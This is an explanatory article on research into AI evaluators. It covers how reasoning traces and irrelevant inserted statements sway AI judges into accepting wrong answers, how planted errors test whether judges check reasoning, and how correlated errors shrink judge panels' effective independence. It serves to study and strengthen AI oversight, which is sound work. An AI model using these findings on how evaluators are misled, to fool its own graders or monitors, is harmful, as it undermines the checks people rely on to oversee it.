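An evaluator may also see the reasoning trace of the model it is grading. The trace could help the evaluator find a mistake, or lead it to accept a wrong answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked evaluators to mark answers as correct or incorrect, with and without the trace. The table uses their results for 500 factual questions. A small Qwen model wrote the answers, and only 23.2% were right.

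| Evaluator | Wrong answers accepted, without trace | Wrong answers accepted, with trace | Right answers rejected, without trace | Right answers rejected, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The reasoning trace made the weakest evaluator accept almost everything. It made Claude much better at catching wrong answers, but Claude also rejected 44% of the right ones. Some of those right answers may have had faulty traces. Rejecting those answers would make sense if the evaluators were grading the reasoning, but they had to judge only the answer.

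On easy school mathematics, Qwen3-8B's verdicts were right 94.6% of the time with the trace and 75.2% without it. But 94% of the answers were correct, and with the trace the evaluator accepted 99% of them. A rule that accepted every answer would have done about as well, so developers should test evaluators on a set with plenty of wrong answers.

Polished reasoning traces from DeepSeek-V3.1 made every evaluator, including the stronger ones, accept more of its answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points to a likely reason. In 85% to 100% of the reviews where AI critics wrongly endorsed an answer, they had adopted its framing instead of checking it.

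Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant statements into traces, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of answers when the trace was intact, 18.4% when the statements came at the beginning, and 39.2% when they came at the end. Making all four opening statements false raised acceptance from 18.4% to 23.4%, so GPT-4o apparently reacted more to the interruption than to whether the statements were true.

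The evaluators in these experiments had to give a verdict without reasoning first. Evaluators that work through the question before answering might be harder to mislead.

### Planting errors to test an evaluator

A developer can find out whether an evaluator checks the reasoning by planting errors in correct work. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes a test built from 720 mathematical solutions, each with an unedited copy and four copies with different errors. One of the four has a changed number in the middle of the working but still gives the correct final answer. An evaluator that rejects solutions with a wrong answer but accepts this copy is probably grading only the answer.

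*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) describes another set of test items, each with one planted error, such as an invented fact or a reversed cause and effect. This lets researchers see which kinds of error an evaluator tends to miss.

An AI judge can avoid an error without noticing it. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), AI models acting as judges ruled on cases in which a lawyer's submission contained a planted error. The models adopted the error in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but they named and corrected it only 9% of the time with ordinary instructions and 25% of the time when the instructions stated that duty. Claude Opus 5 did so 53% and 84% of the time, respectively. The models may have avoided the error by recalling the case, without checking the record.

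Planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that answers questions from a database and withholds doubtful answers. The system withheld 70% to 90% of the answers with planted errors that an AI evaluator was supposed to catch, but only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. The higher figures were inflated, because the system had withheld at least a third of the same answers before anyone added an error.

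The system also passed 11 of the 58 answers in which its evaluator had flagged a planted error in how the query combined the data. The final score was a weighted average, so good results on other checks could make up for the flagged error. A gate that rejected every flagged answer would have stopped all 11.

The test items can be faulty too. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) reports that defective items produced a false finding about AI evaluators, and that four standard checks, which looked only at the evaluators' overall behaviour, failed to locate the problem. The study recommends items whose right answer a program can confirm. A changed number in a calculation meets this condition, but a response an AI model wrote to be "worse" may not.

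### Panels that share mistakes

A vote among several AI evaluators works poorly if they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent evaluators a panel is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the size of the panel and r is the average correlation between its members' errors. For ten evaluators built from five small models, r was 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent evaluators.

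More accurate evaluators shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 comparisons. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent evaluators. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent evaluators would. On 300 comparisons about safety, they were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

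In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found an even weaker panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent evaluators. They agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items but were wrong on 29 of them. If their errors had been independent, almost none of the unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best member at 71.8%.

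The correct label in that study was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed. Some of the models' answers that were marked wrong may therefore be reasonable readings. This matters less for comparing the panel with its best member, because both were scored against the same labels.

Adding a different kind of evaluator can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, which raised the effective number of independent evaluators from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel was right on 91.5% of the 400 comparisons, but GPT, Claude and Grok alone were right on 93.3%.

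Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find mistakes that evaluators share, much as exam boards hide already marked scripts among an examiner's work. They used 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight fact-checking collections to choose a voting method, and a simple majority did best on all eight. The trusted examples may be more useful for measuring how often the whole panel is wrong than for choosing a voting method. They should also be new to the models, because an evaluator that has memorised an answer can get it right without checking anything.
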